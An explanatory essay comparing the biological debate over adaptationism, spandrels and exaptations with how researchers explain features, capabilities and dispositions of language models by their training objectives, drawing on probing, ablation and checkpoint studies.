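# Adaptationism, spandrels and what a model's training objective explains

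## Background: how models are trained and what the dispute is about

Adaptationism is the view, in several versions, that natural selection is the main, best or first explanation of the traits of living things. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked it in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), accusing their colleagues of proposing an adaptive story for every trait. People who study trained AI models have a similar habit of explaining what they find inside a model, or what it tends to do, by the training objective, the quantity that the developers set training up to improve. It is an open question how much of Gould and Lewontin's criticism applies to these explanations.

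In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on an eight-by-eight board. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained a small model on transcripts of randomly generated games, each a list of up to 60 moves. The model was trained only to predict the next move from the moves so far, and its input never included the board itself. Because the state of the board determines which moves are legal, one would expect the model to reconstruct some of it. But at any given moment some squares make no difference to the legal moves, and a model could ignore them and still predict perfectly. Rofin and colleagues could still read the contents of those squares from the model's internal numbers, less accurately than for the squares that mattered but better than chance. This raises the question of whether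 that information serves a purpose.

Saying that information in a model is "there for something" might mean that the finished model uses it, or that it arose because using it reduced the model's errors during training. Information can be useful now without having arisen for that use. The dispute is mostly about the second, historical meaning, but much of the evidence comes from finished models. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers ask why a model gave a certain output for a certain input, but seldom ask why the model developed that behaviour.

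### Tokens, weights and one step of training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes how the model does this for readers from psychology. The model has several dozen layers, and in each layer it computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every position in the text. A mechanism called attention lets the state at one position draw on the states at earlier positions, but not later ones. The model computes its prediction from the state at the last position after the final layer.

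These internal numbers are the model's activations, and they differ from text to text. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer turns one set of activations into the next. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay the same whatever text the model processes. Even the small research model in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), with 16 layers, has 1.48 billion weights.

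To adjust the weights, the developers need a number for how badly the model is doing. That number is the loss. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, uses the unfinished sentence "I like my coffee with cream and". If the next word in the training text is "sugar", the loss for this one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to "sugar":

loss = −log p("sugar")

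With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Training uses the average loss over a large batch of such predictions.

In one step of plain gradient descent, the computer runs a batch of text through the model and works out the average loss. It then calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower that loss, and how steeply. Finally, it changes all the weights at once, each by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, with larger changes where the loss is more sensitive. The weights start out random, and whatever order they end up with comes from repeating this step on batch after batch. Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), an interview with the researcher Naomi Saphra, puts the number of these small changes in the trillions. Nothing in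 the calculation refers to a square on a board, a rule of grammar or a skill.

Models can still learn in an orderly way. Trott describes a 2024 study of models with about 124 million weights. Early in training, their predictions resembled a table of word frequencies, then tables of word pairs, and then tables of longer and longer sequences. This order makes sense given the loss, because a model that has learned nothing else about language does best by giving high probabilities to common words such as "the".

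### Three stages and several objectives

Developers usually train a current language model in three stages, and the quantity they improve changes along the way.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Its objective is the one just described, accurate prediction of the next token. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole course of training for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on another 100 billion from a collection meant to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text they can handle. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) gives a total of more than 10 trillion text tokens for Claude Opus 5, a commercial model from July 2026.

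In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues that show how an assistant should answer. The loss usually has the same form as before. Many developers then add a round of preference tuning, which raises the probability of the better of two candidate answers relative to the worse one.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a reward score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from checking whether the answer to a math problem is correct, or from a judgment of quality where no such check exists. OpenAI says it trains its reasoning models this way to produce a long chain of thought before they respond.

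So a deployed model has had several training objectives, and anyone who explains a trait by its training objective has to specify which one. The stages also differ greatly in length. Ettinger and colleagues needed roughly 56 days for their larger reasoning model, about 47 for pretraining and its extensions and about nine for everything after. The boundary between the stages is also blurred, because they deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the later pretraining text to prepare the model for the stages that followed.

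Researchers disagree about how much the short later stages of training can be responsible for. Laubrock describes an influential view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that the later stages mainly teach it a format and a style. If that is right, most of what is inside a deployed model comes from text prediction. Laubrock's experiments support the view for the model's internal representation of a text. They also show that the later stages make some of the model's judgments considerably better and others worse, so a tendency in the model's answers may have a different origin from the information those answers draw on.

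### What there is to explain, and how researchers look for it

The dispute is about three kinds of trait. A *feature* is a property of the input that one can read from a model's activations, usually as a direction in them. A direction represents a property if a fixed weighted sum of the activations at some layer and position tracks that property. One example of a feature is the contents of a single square on an Othello board.

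A *capability* is something a model can do when prompted or given the task, such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is better at this than an earlier model. Anthropic did not train it specifically for this work and attributes such skills to general improvements.

A *disposition* is something a model tends to do across situations. When Anthropic tested the same model, it found a surprising number of cases where the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

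Researchers find features with a *probe*, a simple classifier or regression that they train to read a property from the activations. Rofin and colleagues used probes to recover the Othello board. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it in its answers. Laubrock tested six open models and their post-trained versions on whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. A classifier that looked only at short sequences of words also did well, so anything that processed the text could have picked up the information from its wording.

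To find out what a model depends on, researchers use *ablation*, which means removing a component or signal and seeing what gets worse. Trott and a co-author studied how models tell apart the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Certain attention heads, the components that move information between positions, linked "lamb" to the word that settles its sense. Switching off these heads hurt the models' ability to distinguish senses more than switching off random heads did. The models still kept some of this ability, especially the larger ones, where other heads did overlapping work.

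Ablation provides only limited evidence on the Othello question. In the Quanta interview, Saphra points out that a neuron may interact strongly with the rest of the network, so shutting it off can damage a skill for reasons unrelated to what the neuron seemed to do. Even a clean result would be about the finished model and would not show how the component came to be there.

Studying the origins of a feature requires *checkpoints*, saved copies of a model from different points in training. When Trott repeated the ablation on successive checkpoints, removing the heads did no harm early on, before the model could tell the senses apart. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) tracks many features across checkpoints and finds that most begin to form around one particular point in training, with more complex ones appearing later. Companies rarely publish the checkpoints of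 their commercial models. Ettinger and colleagues released all of theirs, which is one reason so much research on the origins of features uses small open models.

### Natural selection in outline

The biological side of the comparison needs equally little machinery. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary:

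1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
2. Differential reproduction: different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in how well they do.

While these conditions hold, the population will change. One of Lewontin's examples involves molecules rather than organisms. RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, can multiply in a test tube with the right enzyme and raw materials. Copying errors supply the variation, and copies of an altered molecule inherit the alteration. When the experimenters added a substance that interferes with copying, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. The mutant therefore takes over in a tube with the substance because it is resistant.

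A trait with that sort of history is an *adaptation*, meaning that it exists because selection favoured its effects in the past. Lewontin stressed that the conditions for selection are very general. They specify no mechanism of inheritance and don't require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in an excess of broth will undergo selection if one divides faster. It is far from obvious that training a model meets even conditions this general, because gradient descent, as described above, adjusts a single set of weights and produces no offspring.

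Reasoning from what a trait is for has a respectable record in biology. Biderman and colleagues cite an orchid from Madagascar, with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long, that Darwin examined in 1862. Darwin argued that since the plant reproduced, some animal had to be carrying its pollen, and that this animal would need an extraordinarily long tongue to reach the nectar. He predicted that Madagascar had a moth with such a tongue, and it was found more than four decades later. The prediction was good because it was specific. It rested on a definite requirement, that the plant could not reproduce unless something reached the nectar, and the search could have failed to find the moth.

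### The objective-first reading

The *objective-first reading* applies similar reasoning to trained models. It explains a learned feature by assuming that the feature exists because it improved the training objective. The same assumption can be extended to capabilities and dispositions. It is a claim about past causes, and the usual argument for it is that training lowered the loss and the feature is in the trained model, so the feature is there because it lowered the loss. This argument moves from a premise about the whole model to a conclusion about one part of it.

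People use the reading in two opposite ways. One is to argue that every feature must help prediction, because training would not otherwise have produced it. Saphra gives an example from image classifiers, where some neurons respond strongly only to pictures of one class, such as cats. An observer may then think, "clearly this is what the model needs to make good predictions". Saphra warns against this inference, and in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* she compares such explanations to the folk tale of how the leopard got his spots. Rofin and colleagues make a milder complaint. They write that most earlier work took a "teleological perspective" and viewed each feature through its role in the finished model. They consider this useful for working out how a model computes its answers, but of little help in finding out what in training produced the feature.

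The opposite use begins with the same objective and dismisses whatever falls outside it. If a model's training was for prediction, then prediction is what the model really does and everything else about it is a mere accident. The website You On AI Field Guide's *Spandrels of AI Systems* puts it in biological terms: text prediction is the "only genuine adaptation" of language models, and reasoning and creativity are byproducts of the complexity that fluent prediction requires. (For a model that has also had reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the first half of this is already doubtful, since correct solutions were then an objective too.)

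The two uses lead to opposite conclusions about the same squares in the Othello model. Someone who follows the first will conclude that the seemingly irrelevant squares must be useful, perhaps for predicting later moves, while someone who follows the second will call them a leftover with no explanation of their own. Neither has looked at how the model came to encode the squares, so both conclusions need testing. The test would have to establish which parts of the training signal pushed the weights towards encoding those squares, and an experimenter can measure that by rerunning the training because the model is so small.

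## Adaptationism and the Gould–Lewontin critique

Evolutionary biologists can rarely rerun the history they want to explain, so they work from the living organism, its relatives and some fossils. Since the nineteenth century they have argued about how much of what they see is due to natural selection alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* identifies Ronald Fisher's *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930) as the central text of one side. Fisher treated selection as the only important influence on how traits evolve, while Sewall Wright thought other causes, including chance, also played a large part. By the 1970s many biologists were building models to show why a particular behaviour or body part was the best available. Others, following Motoo Kimura, held that selection had little to do with most variation in DNA and proteins.

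Gould and Lewontin's 1979 paper contributed to this older argument. Like Darwin, they considered selection the most important mechanism of evolution, but they objected to a habit of reasoning.

### San Marco and the two-step programme

The paper opens with the example of St Mark's Cathedral in Venice. The central dome rests on rounded arches, and wherever two arches meet at a right angle they leave a tapering triangular space beneath the dome. Gould and Lewontin call these spaces spandrels, a word that later critics disputed. Each of the four spandrels contains a mosaic of an evangelist and, in the narrow part below, a man pouring water from a pitcher, who represents one of four biblical rivers. Any dome set on four such arches leaves four triangles, and the artists decorated what was there. The figures fit so well that a visitor might suppose the architect made the triangles to hold them.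 The artists also divided the circles of figures in the dome into quarters to match the four triangles.

Gould and Lewontin compare the mistaken visitor to Dr Pangloss, the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks that noses exist to carry spectacles. They accuse biologists of making the same mistake in two steps. Biologists first divide an organism into traits and explain each one as the best design for some function. If a trait turns out to be less than ideal, they call it a trade-off that improves another part and makes the whole the best possible compromise. They therefore attribute even badly designed parts to selection.

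Dividing an organism into traits can introduce mistakes before anyone tries to explain the traits. Gould and Lewontin describe the human chin as the product of two zones of growth in the jaw, so someone who asks what the chin is for may be asking about something that selection never shaped as a unit.

Gould and Lewontin expected biologists to protest that everyone accepts causes of evolution other than natural selection. They answered that biologists accept these causes in principle but then give them almost no role in explaining evolution. For example, a biologist will agree that chance can change a population, but add that it matters only in populations so small that they will probably die out anyway.

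The paper lists four styles of argument that keep the habit going:

1. If one adaptive explanation fails, try another. Biologists first thought that the zigzag edges of some clam shells strengthened the shell, and later that they kept out large particles.
2. If no other explanation is at hand, assume that one exists. Two researchers looked for a link between genetic variety and the stability of the deep-sea environment and found none. They concluded that different groups of animals must have different adaptive strategies.
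3. Blame ignorance of how the animal lives. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, argued in 1899 that differences between habitats too slight for us to notice might matter greatly to a snail.
4. Point to a present use and ignore everything else about the trait. A museum in Boston suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* used its tiny front legs to help it get up from the ground.

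Gould and Lewontin accepted that *Tyrannosaurus* used its front legs for something. But its ancestors had longer front legs, so biologists need to explain why these legs shrank. Gould and Lewontin suggested that they shrank as the head and hind legs became larger, which biologists can test by studying how body parts change in proportion to one another.

Gould and Lewontin also concede that the newer account of the clam shells may be right, and that trying a second explanation is not in itself a mistake. They object that when an adaptive story fails, people only ever replace it with another adaptive story. Since people can always think of one more, no observation will count against the assumption that the trait is for something.

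### The stuffed bluebird

Gould and Lewontin's main example is an experiment that David Barash published in 1976. Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds while the resident male was away looking for food, and counted how often the returning male was aggressive towards the stuffed bird and towards his own mate. He did this three times at each nest, ten days apart, once before the female had laid her eggs and twice afterwards. At first the males were very aggressive towards the stuffed bird and fairly aggressive towards their mates. Both kinds of aggression then declined, and aggression towards the mate fell almost to zero.

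Barash explained this by the risk of raising another male's young. Before the eggs are laid, a rival could still father the chicks, so the male benefits from attacking him, and even from driving away a mate who may have been unfaithful if he can find a new one. That risk ends once the eggs are laid.

At each later visit the breeding season was further along, but the male had also seen the model before, so either change could explain his behaviour. Gould and Lewontin suggest that he simply recognised the fake. As an easy test, they propose showing the model to a male for the first time after the eggs are laid. He should stay fairly calm if Barash was right, but attack if the males in the experiment had learned to recognise the fake.

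In 1978 Morton and two colleagues repeated the study with a related species, the eastern bluebird, and added a stuffed female. No male attacked his mate. Females often approached the stuffed male, and they attacked the stuffed female more than males attacked the stuffed male. Morton and colleagues conjectured that unattached females were scarce in their species and plentiful in Barash's, so a male eastern bluebird that drove his mate away might not find another. They did not conclude that Barash's story was wrong. They wrote that both sets of results were consistent with evolutionary theory, and they presumed that the results of any careful study would be. Gould and Lewontin asked what good a theory is if it cannot fail in a careful study.

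The case is a better illustration of the critique than a refutation of Barash. Two nests could not have established much, but Morton and colleagues used a different species and a changed design, so their result doesn't show that Barash was wrong about mountain bluebirds. Morton and colleagues' conjecture was also testable, because someone could have counted the unattached females in both species. In both studies, the researchers' mistake was to stop once they had an adaptive story that fitted.

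### Five alternatives to direct adaptation

Gould and Lewontin then set out other possible explanations for a trait, beginning with chance. Only some members of a population breed in each generation, so variants of a gene become more or less common by luck, a process called genetic drift. If the population has N members and the better of two variants has a reproductive advantage of s, the worse variant will often take over completely when Ns is around 1 or smaller, as with a one per cent advantage in a population of a hundred. Even in a large population, a new favourable mutation has a probability of only about 2s of spreading, so one with a one per cent advantage disappears about 98 times in 100. We therefore cannot safely assume that the right mutation will sooner or later arise and spread.

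Another possibility is that selection acted on something else and changed the trait as a side effect. When mice are selected only for body size, their brain size also changes, roughly in proportion to body size raised to the power 0.35. At that rate, a mouse lineage that doubled in body size would have brains about 27 per cent larger, and the increase would not need its own adaptive explanation. In some mites, flies and beetles that feed on short-lived fungi, females reproduce while they are still larvae, and the young eat their mother from the inside. Gould and Lewontin think that selection favoured the fast turnover of generations, and that the larval form of the mothers is a byproduct.

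Selection and adaptation can also occur separately. Suppose a mutation doubles the number of eggs an animal lays. It will spread, but if there is no more food than before, the extra young die and the animals are no better suited to their surroundings. Adaptation without selection occurs in sponges and corals. Many are well shaped for the currents they live in because the current moulds them as they grow. Genetically identical members of one colony take different shapes in different places, so selection among genes cannot explain the differences.

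The fourth alternative is that selection did produce an adaptation, but other adaptations would have worked equally well. On windy, rocky coasts in the Bahamas, populations of the land snail *Cerion* nearly always develop white, thick, squat shells. The shells can become white in at least two ways, thick in two and squat in three, and all twelve combinations occur. Selection may well explain why the shells are white, thick and squat, but history explains why the combination differs from island to island.

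The last alternative is the one from the cathedral, in which an organism uses something that already existed for other reasons. The German palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher had studied a branching pattern that recurs in the ribs, colours and mineral structure of mollusc shells. In most species it seems to have no function. Some of the coloured shells are buried in mud or covered by a layer too thick for any animal to see the pattern. But one flattened clam has translucent triangles in an otherwise opaque shell, and symbiotic algae grow beneath them. The triangles are useful to that clam, but this use does not explain why molluscs in general have the pattern.

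Most of these alternatives still involve some selection. In replying to the paper, defenders of adaptationism could therefore accept nearly all of the examples and ask what exactly Gould and Lewontin were attacking.

### Three kinds of adaptationism

Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, separates three positions that both sides of the debate tended to conflate. *Empirical adaptationism* holds that selection is so powerful, and the variation it works on so unrestricted, that one can largely predict and explain the results of evolution from selection alone. *Explanatory adaptationism* holds that the apparent design of organisms is the central problem of biology and that selection solves it. *Methodological adaptationism* is the advice to look for adaptation and good design when studying an organism.

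None of the three implies another, so evidence against one may not count against the others. Kimura's theory that most molecular variation is due to mutation and drift directly contradicts empirical adaptationism about molecules, but the biologist Richard Dawkins saw no threat in it. Even if selection accounted for only one per cent of molecular change, he could still say that this one per cent produced eyes and wings, and the rest is irrelevant to someone interested in apparent design.

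A biologist can also accept that selection is powerful and still reject the advice. Godfrey-Smith suggests George C. Williams as a possible example. Williams favoured explanations by selection, but insisted in 1966 that biologists should call something an adaptation only when they have to. He also complained that biologists had no sound and generally accepted procedure for answering the question "What is its function?" and relied largely on taste and intuition. Conversely, the advice might be good even if selection is often weak. Developmental constraints are hard to observe directly, but a biologist can first work out the best design and then look for constraints where the real organism departs from it.

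Godfrey-Smith reads Gould and Lewontin as attacking the empirical claim and the advice. The explanatory claim is harder to attack with evidence, because it is about which question matters most. Godfrey-Smith asks, "Important to whom?" Toenails have an evolutionary history just as eyes do, though fewer people marvel at them. Dawkins and the philosopher Daniel Dennett answer that before Darwin apparent design was the best argument for a creator, so explaining it matters to our whole view of the world. Godfrey-Smith largely accepts this but thinks it belongs to philosophy, since the importance of the question doesn't make selection any stronger in a population of snails. He also finds that both writers sometimes slide into the empirical claim. Dennett, for example, wrote that biologists baffled by an apparently bad design have repeatedly found that they had underestimated nature's ingenuity.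 That is a claim about what organisms are like, so drift and constraint are relevant to it.

### Optimality models as tests

If empirical adaptationism is a claim about the world, there ought to be a way to test it. Biologists usually express an adaptive hypothesis as an optimality model, which specifies the options open to an organism and a measure of success, and then calculates the best option. Suppose a bird can lay any number of eggs k up to ten, and crowding reduces each chick's chance of survival to 1 − k/10. The expected number of surviving chicks is then

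k × (1 − k/10)

The number of surviving chicks is highest, at 2.5, when the clutch has five eggs, so the model predicts clutches of five. If the birds lay four, an adaptationist can add a cost to the mother's health that lowers the prediction to four. That cost may be a real discovery about the mother, or it may just be a way to rescue the adaptive explanation, which is what Gould and Lewontin objected to.

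In 1994, the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed a way to test adaptationism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, they distinguish three claims about a trait: that selection played some part in its evolution, that selection was an important cause, and that selection is a sufficient explanation and the trait is the best of the available alternatives. Empirical adaptationism says that the third claim holds for most traits above the molecular level. To test it for one trait, a biologist compares a model that includes only selection with one that adds other factors, such as drift or genetic constraints. Selection is sufficient for that trait if the selection-only model predicts the observations accurately and equally well across the population, and adding the other factors brings no real improvement. Testing the general claim requires results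 for many traits, but Orzack and Sober found only four sufficiently detailed analyses in the literature.

This answers the charge that adaptationism cannot fail, since the selection-only model can fail the test. But as the philosopher Robert Brandon and the biologist Mark Rausher pointed out, a selection-only model might pass even though a drift-only model would have done just as well. Godfrey-Smith therefore suggests comparing models of similar complexity, some built around selection and others around something else. He also suggests comparing species. If a trait in one animal is more like that of unrelated species with the same way of life than that of its close relatives, selection has overridden history for that trait.

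Zhang (2022), in *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, doubts that any such procedure can settle the question for traits in general. In one scenario, from Wright, a species consists of many partly isolated groups. Drift carries one group through a stage in which its members do worse, selection then improves the group beyond where it started, and migrants spread the improvement to the other groups. Both drift and selection were necessary for the improvement, so it makes no sense to ask which contributed more, and more data would not help. Zhang adds that nobody knows how to draw a representative sample of "all traits", because there is no agreed list to draw from. A biologist can still test whether selection alone predicts clutch size in one species of bird, but generalizing from such results to "most traits" looks doubtful.

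### Mayr's defence and Novick's objection

Many biologists would defend adaptationist reasoning by pointing to what it has discovered. The best-known reply of this kind is Ernst Mayr's *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983). Mayr agreed with much of the criticism, calling the attack on unsupported adaptive explanations fully justified and accepting that organisms are integrated wholes. But he thought that few biologists still believed in perfect design, and that asking what a structure does had been extraordinarily productive. For example, asking why veins have valves helped William Harvey discover that blood circulates.

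Mayr also saw nothing wrong with trying a second adaptive explanation when the first fails. Researchers studying how birds navigate tested the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell one after another, and nobody accused them of telling stories. Almost any change might have happened by chance, but biologists can probably never prove that it did, whereas they can show that selection would favour a trait. Mayr concluded that they must try selective explanations first and turn to chance only when all of these have failed.

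His strongest example is that unrelated fleas living on the same kind of host have independently acquired similar bristles, matched to the host's hair. The match is so close that a specialist can glance at a newly found flea and correctly infer some of its host's characteristics. This is a risky prediction, like Darwin's about the moth. The example of Harvey's valves gives weaker support. Harvey worked more than two centuries before *On the Origin of Species* and wanted to know what the valves do in a living body, so his success shows the value of asking what a part does now, but not that a part's present function is a good guide to its history.

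Other defenders addressed the charge that adaptationist reasoning is circular or empty. The subtitle of Dennett's 1983 paper *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* describes it as a defense of the "Panglossian paradigm", named after the philosopher in *Candide*. Dennett recommended describing animals as if they had beliefs and goals, and used the alarm calls of vervet monkeys to show how such descriptions can generate data and testable anecdotes. He later went further, calling adaptationist thinking "the heart and soul of evolutionary biology" and saying that the life sciences would collapse without it. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is a rash claim to make about any method. Kant was equally confident that nobody would ever explain a blade of grass by natural laws without design, but Darwin did so within seventy years.

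*Adaptationalist imperatives and panglossian paradigms* (1985) defends the programme on more general grounds. It argues that natural selection is an extremal theory, one that treats some quantity as being at its maximum or minimum, and that the supposed defects are essential features of research based on any such theory. On this view, it is legitimate and normal to revise the clutch model's assumptions about trade-offs when its prediction is wrong, but the argument doesn't establish when a biologist should stop revising.

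Finally, Mayr wrote that all the alternatives ultimately depend on selection, so they are "simply legitimate forms" of the adaptationist programme. In *One Kind of Adaptationism*, Novick calls this response both entirely sensible and quite outrageous. It is sensible if adaptation is the one big question, because growth patterns and history then matter only for what they reveal about adaptation. But anyone interested in those patterns for their own sake will find it outrageous, because selection only partly explains them.

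Godfrey-Smith's three claims are logically independent, but Novick takes the exchange as evidence that the arguments for the empirical claim and the methodological advice both rely on explanatory adaptationism. A selection-only model may explain why the birds lay five eggs when others in the population laid four or six, but it cannot explain why some other kind of clutch never arose, perhaps because the birds' development rules it out. An adaptationist who admits that both are good questions has made a modest claim that any opponent could accept. To make a claim that opponents would dispute, the adaptationist has to say that the important question is why the birds lay five eggs rather than four or six, and measuring clutches cannot settle which question is more important. The methodological advice also depends on a judgment of importance, because looking for adaptations first may be a good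 way to find them, but it is the best way to study evolution only if adaptations are what one most wants to find.

Novick admits that the argument depends on what should be called "adaptationism", and reserves the word for views strong enough to rule out their rivals. Readers who would also call the modest claims adaptationist can keep Godfrey-Smith's division, which remains useful for deciding which evidence bears on which claim. But the division alone would miss Novick's point that two biologists may agree on every fact about a trait and still disagree about whether they have explained it.

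### Which answers a question allows

Lloyd (2015), in *Adaptationism and the Logic of Research Questions*, accepts that adaptations are everywhere and that looking for them is reasonable, but thinks Mayr's advice does more harm than its mild reputation suggests. The harm begins with the wording of the question. If a biologist asks "What is the function of this trait?", every proper answer has the form "Its function is F", and if F fails, the biologist tries G. "It is a byproduct of selection on something else" does not answer that question, so it can only count as a failure to find an answer. Lloyd prefers to ask which evolutionary factors account for the trait's form and distribution. The possible answers then include function, ancestry, genetic linkage, byproducts and combinations of these. Researchers may still investigate function first, provided they start by asking whether the trait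 has one.

Lloyd's main case is the female orgasm. In 1979 the anthropologist Donald Symons proposed that it is a byproduct of selection on males. Male and female embryos begin with the same body plan, which is also why men have nipples. Selection maintains orgasm in males because of its role in reproduction, and females develop the corresponding nerves, muscles and erectile tissue from the same beginnings. This is a causal hypothesis with evidence of its own, and Lloyd assembled 35 studies covering more than 141,000 women that bear on it. Yet critics wrote as if no evidence had been offered. One group argued that nobody could show the trait to be a byproduct without first searching for signs of special design and failing to find them. Lloyd replies that they treated the byproduct hypothesis as a null hypothesis, the thing left over when every positive idea has failed, and that nothing can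 count in favour of a leftover. Ruling out ten functions is no substitute for evidence about development. Nor does evidence for a function exclude the other causes, since selection, drift and constraint can all act on the same trait. (Lloyd has defended the byproduct account for decades and is hardly a neutral party, but the point about evidence does not depend on that account being right.)

Lloyd is more even-handed about when to stop looking for a function. Tree frogs are green, and camouflage among leaves seems a sufficient explanation. Glass frogs are green too, but they produce the colour differently, and some researchers wondered why. Ordinary tree frogs stand out in infrared because they absorb it while leaves reflect it. Glass frogs also reflect it, so they blend in. Their range matches that of pit vipers, which hunt by sensing infrared. Searching again for a function, even after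 a good first answer, revealed something new. Lloyd concedes that neither her approach nor Mayr's has a rule for when such a search should end.

Bausman, in *The Role of Starting Points to Order Investigation*, objects that Lloyd has condemned adaptationists for something they don't do. Bausman argues that Lloyd's scheme is too simple to describe their method. In that scheme, the first question they ask limits them to one kind of answer, but the question may only settle where an investigation begins. Mayr's version of the method does allow more than one answer, since he wrote that biologists should keep searching until they find the function or show that the feature is an incidental byproduct. But he also wrote that they may turn to chance only after all attempts to find a selective explanation have failed, and Gould and Lewontin complained that there is always another attempt to make. Whether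 Lloyd's criticism applies to a particular biologist therefore depends on what that biologist would accept as positive evidence for a byproduct, and on whether they look for it before they run out of functions to try.

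## Spandrels, exaptations and vestiges

Finding positive evidence that a trait is a byproduct requires knowing how byproducts differ from adaptations. It helps to separate the question of why the trait arose from the question of what, if anything, keeps it in the population now. People easily confuse the two because they often have the same answer. For example, a finch's beak became strong because strong beaks cracked more nuts, and it stays strong for the same reason.

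Darwin described a trait whose current use, he argued, does not explain its origin. The bones of a young mammal's skull have not yet fused, and the open seams between them, called sutures, make birth easier or even possible. Young birds and reptiles also have sutures, though they only have to get out of a broken egg. Darwin therefore inferred that sutures arose from "the laws of growth" rather than as an adaptation for birth, and that mammals took advantage of them later.

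Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, pointed out that biologists had no word for such a trait. Williams would not have called the sutures an adaptation, because he kept that word for traits that selection built for their current role. The biologist Walter Bock would have, because he applied it to any feature that helps an organism survive and reproduce. Gould and Vrba followed Williams and proposed the word *exaptation* for a trait that evolved for a different use, or for no use, and was later co-opted for its current one. They suggested the broader word *aptation* for any useful trait, whatever its history.

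| Term | Why the trait arose | What keeps it now | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Selection favoured its effect | Usually the same effect | The nut-cracking beak of a finch |
| Spandrel | It followed necessarily from the structure of the whole | The structure it comes with | The hollow in a coiled snail shell |
| Exaptation | Selection for another use, or no selection for it at all | Its new use | Feathers, as used in flight |
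| Vestige | Selection favoured an effect that it has since lost | Nothing; it has not yet disappeared | The tiny wings of the kiwi |
| Random effect | Chance, with no link to any selected trait | Nothing; it makes no difference to reproduction | A mutation that changes nothing about how the organism works |

A trait can belong to more than one of these categories. When a snail winds its shell around an axis, it leaves a hollow along the axis called the umbilicus, and some snails brood their eggs there. Gould uses this example in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype* (1997). The hollow is a spandrel by origin. It is also an exaptation in the brooding species, but in most other snails it is only a spandrel.

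Spandrels are a special kind of byproduct. Buss, Haselton and colleagues, in *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (1998), give the whiteness of bones as an example of a byproduct. Bones contain a lot of calcium, presumably because it makes them strong, and the calcium also makes them white. They distinguish byproducts from random effects, which have no connection to anything that selection favoured. (Their own use of "spandrel" is narrower than Gould's. In their summary they apply it only to byproducts that have acquired a function, and call the rest functionless byproducts.)

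*Splendor and misery of adaptation* notes that Darwin also knew of organs with no present function, which he called rudiments. Such vestiges still need a historical explanation. Buss and colleagues imagine that today's flying birds one day stop flying. To explain why those birds still had feathers, a biologist would have to mention insulation, then flight, and then a period without flight too short for selection to remove the feathers. Traits that selection no longer maintains tend to decay, because harmful mutations build up and other parts of the body compete for the same resources. But decay takes time, so a vestige can look well designed for a job it no longer does.

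### Feathers and hyenas

Gould and Vrba's main example is a common account of how birds evolved, though they don't insist that it is right. In this account, small running dinosaurs first evolved feathers for warmth. Larger feathers on the arms then helped them catch insects, and these feathered arms later proved useful for flight. The black heron of Africa also uses its wings for shade. It stands in shallow water and spreads them forward like an umbrella, which helps it see fish. Its wings appear no different from those of related herons that don't hunt this way, so the wing is an exaptation for shading. The posture seems to have a genetic basis, and Gould and Vrba count it as an adaptation for fishing.

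They also wrote that finding a feathered running dinosaur in the ancestry of birds would confirm part of the account. Since the 1990s, palaeontologists in China have found several flightless dinosaurs with feathers or simple feather-like filaments, all close relatives of the first birds. These fossils are good evidence that feathers came before flight, but they don't show whether feathers first evolved for warmth.

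The spotted hyena is a harder case. Females are larger than males and dominate them, and their genitals look almost exactly like a male's. When two members of a clan meet, each lifts a hind leg and lets the other sniff its genitals for 10 to 15 seconds. Hans Kruuk, the leading expert on the species, wrote in 1972 that he could think of no purpose for the females' male-like genitals other than this ceremony.

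Gould and Vrba proposed that the unusual genitals of female spotted hyenas began as a side effect of high levels of androgens, the male sex hormones. The penis and the clitoris develop from the same tissue, and high androgen levels enlarge the clitoris and fuse the labia into something like a scrotum. If androgens also made the females large and dominant, selection for size and dominance would have produced these genitals automatically. The hyenas could then have started using them in greetings. In 1979, Racey and Skinner found no difference in androgen levels between male and female spotted hyenas. In the two other hyena species they compared, the females had much lower androgen levels than the males, ordinary genitals and no dominance over males.

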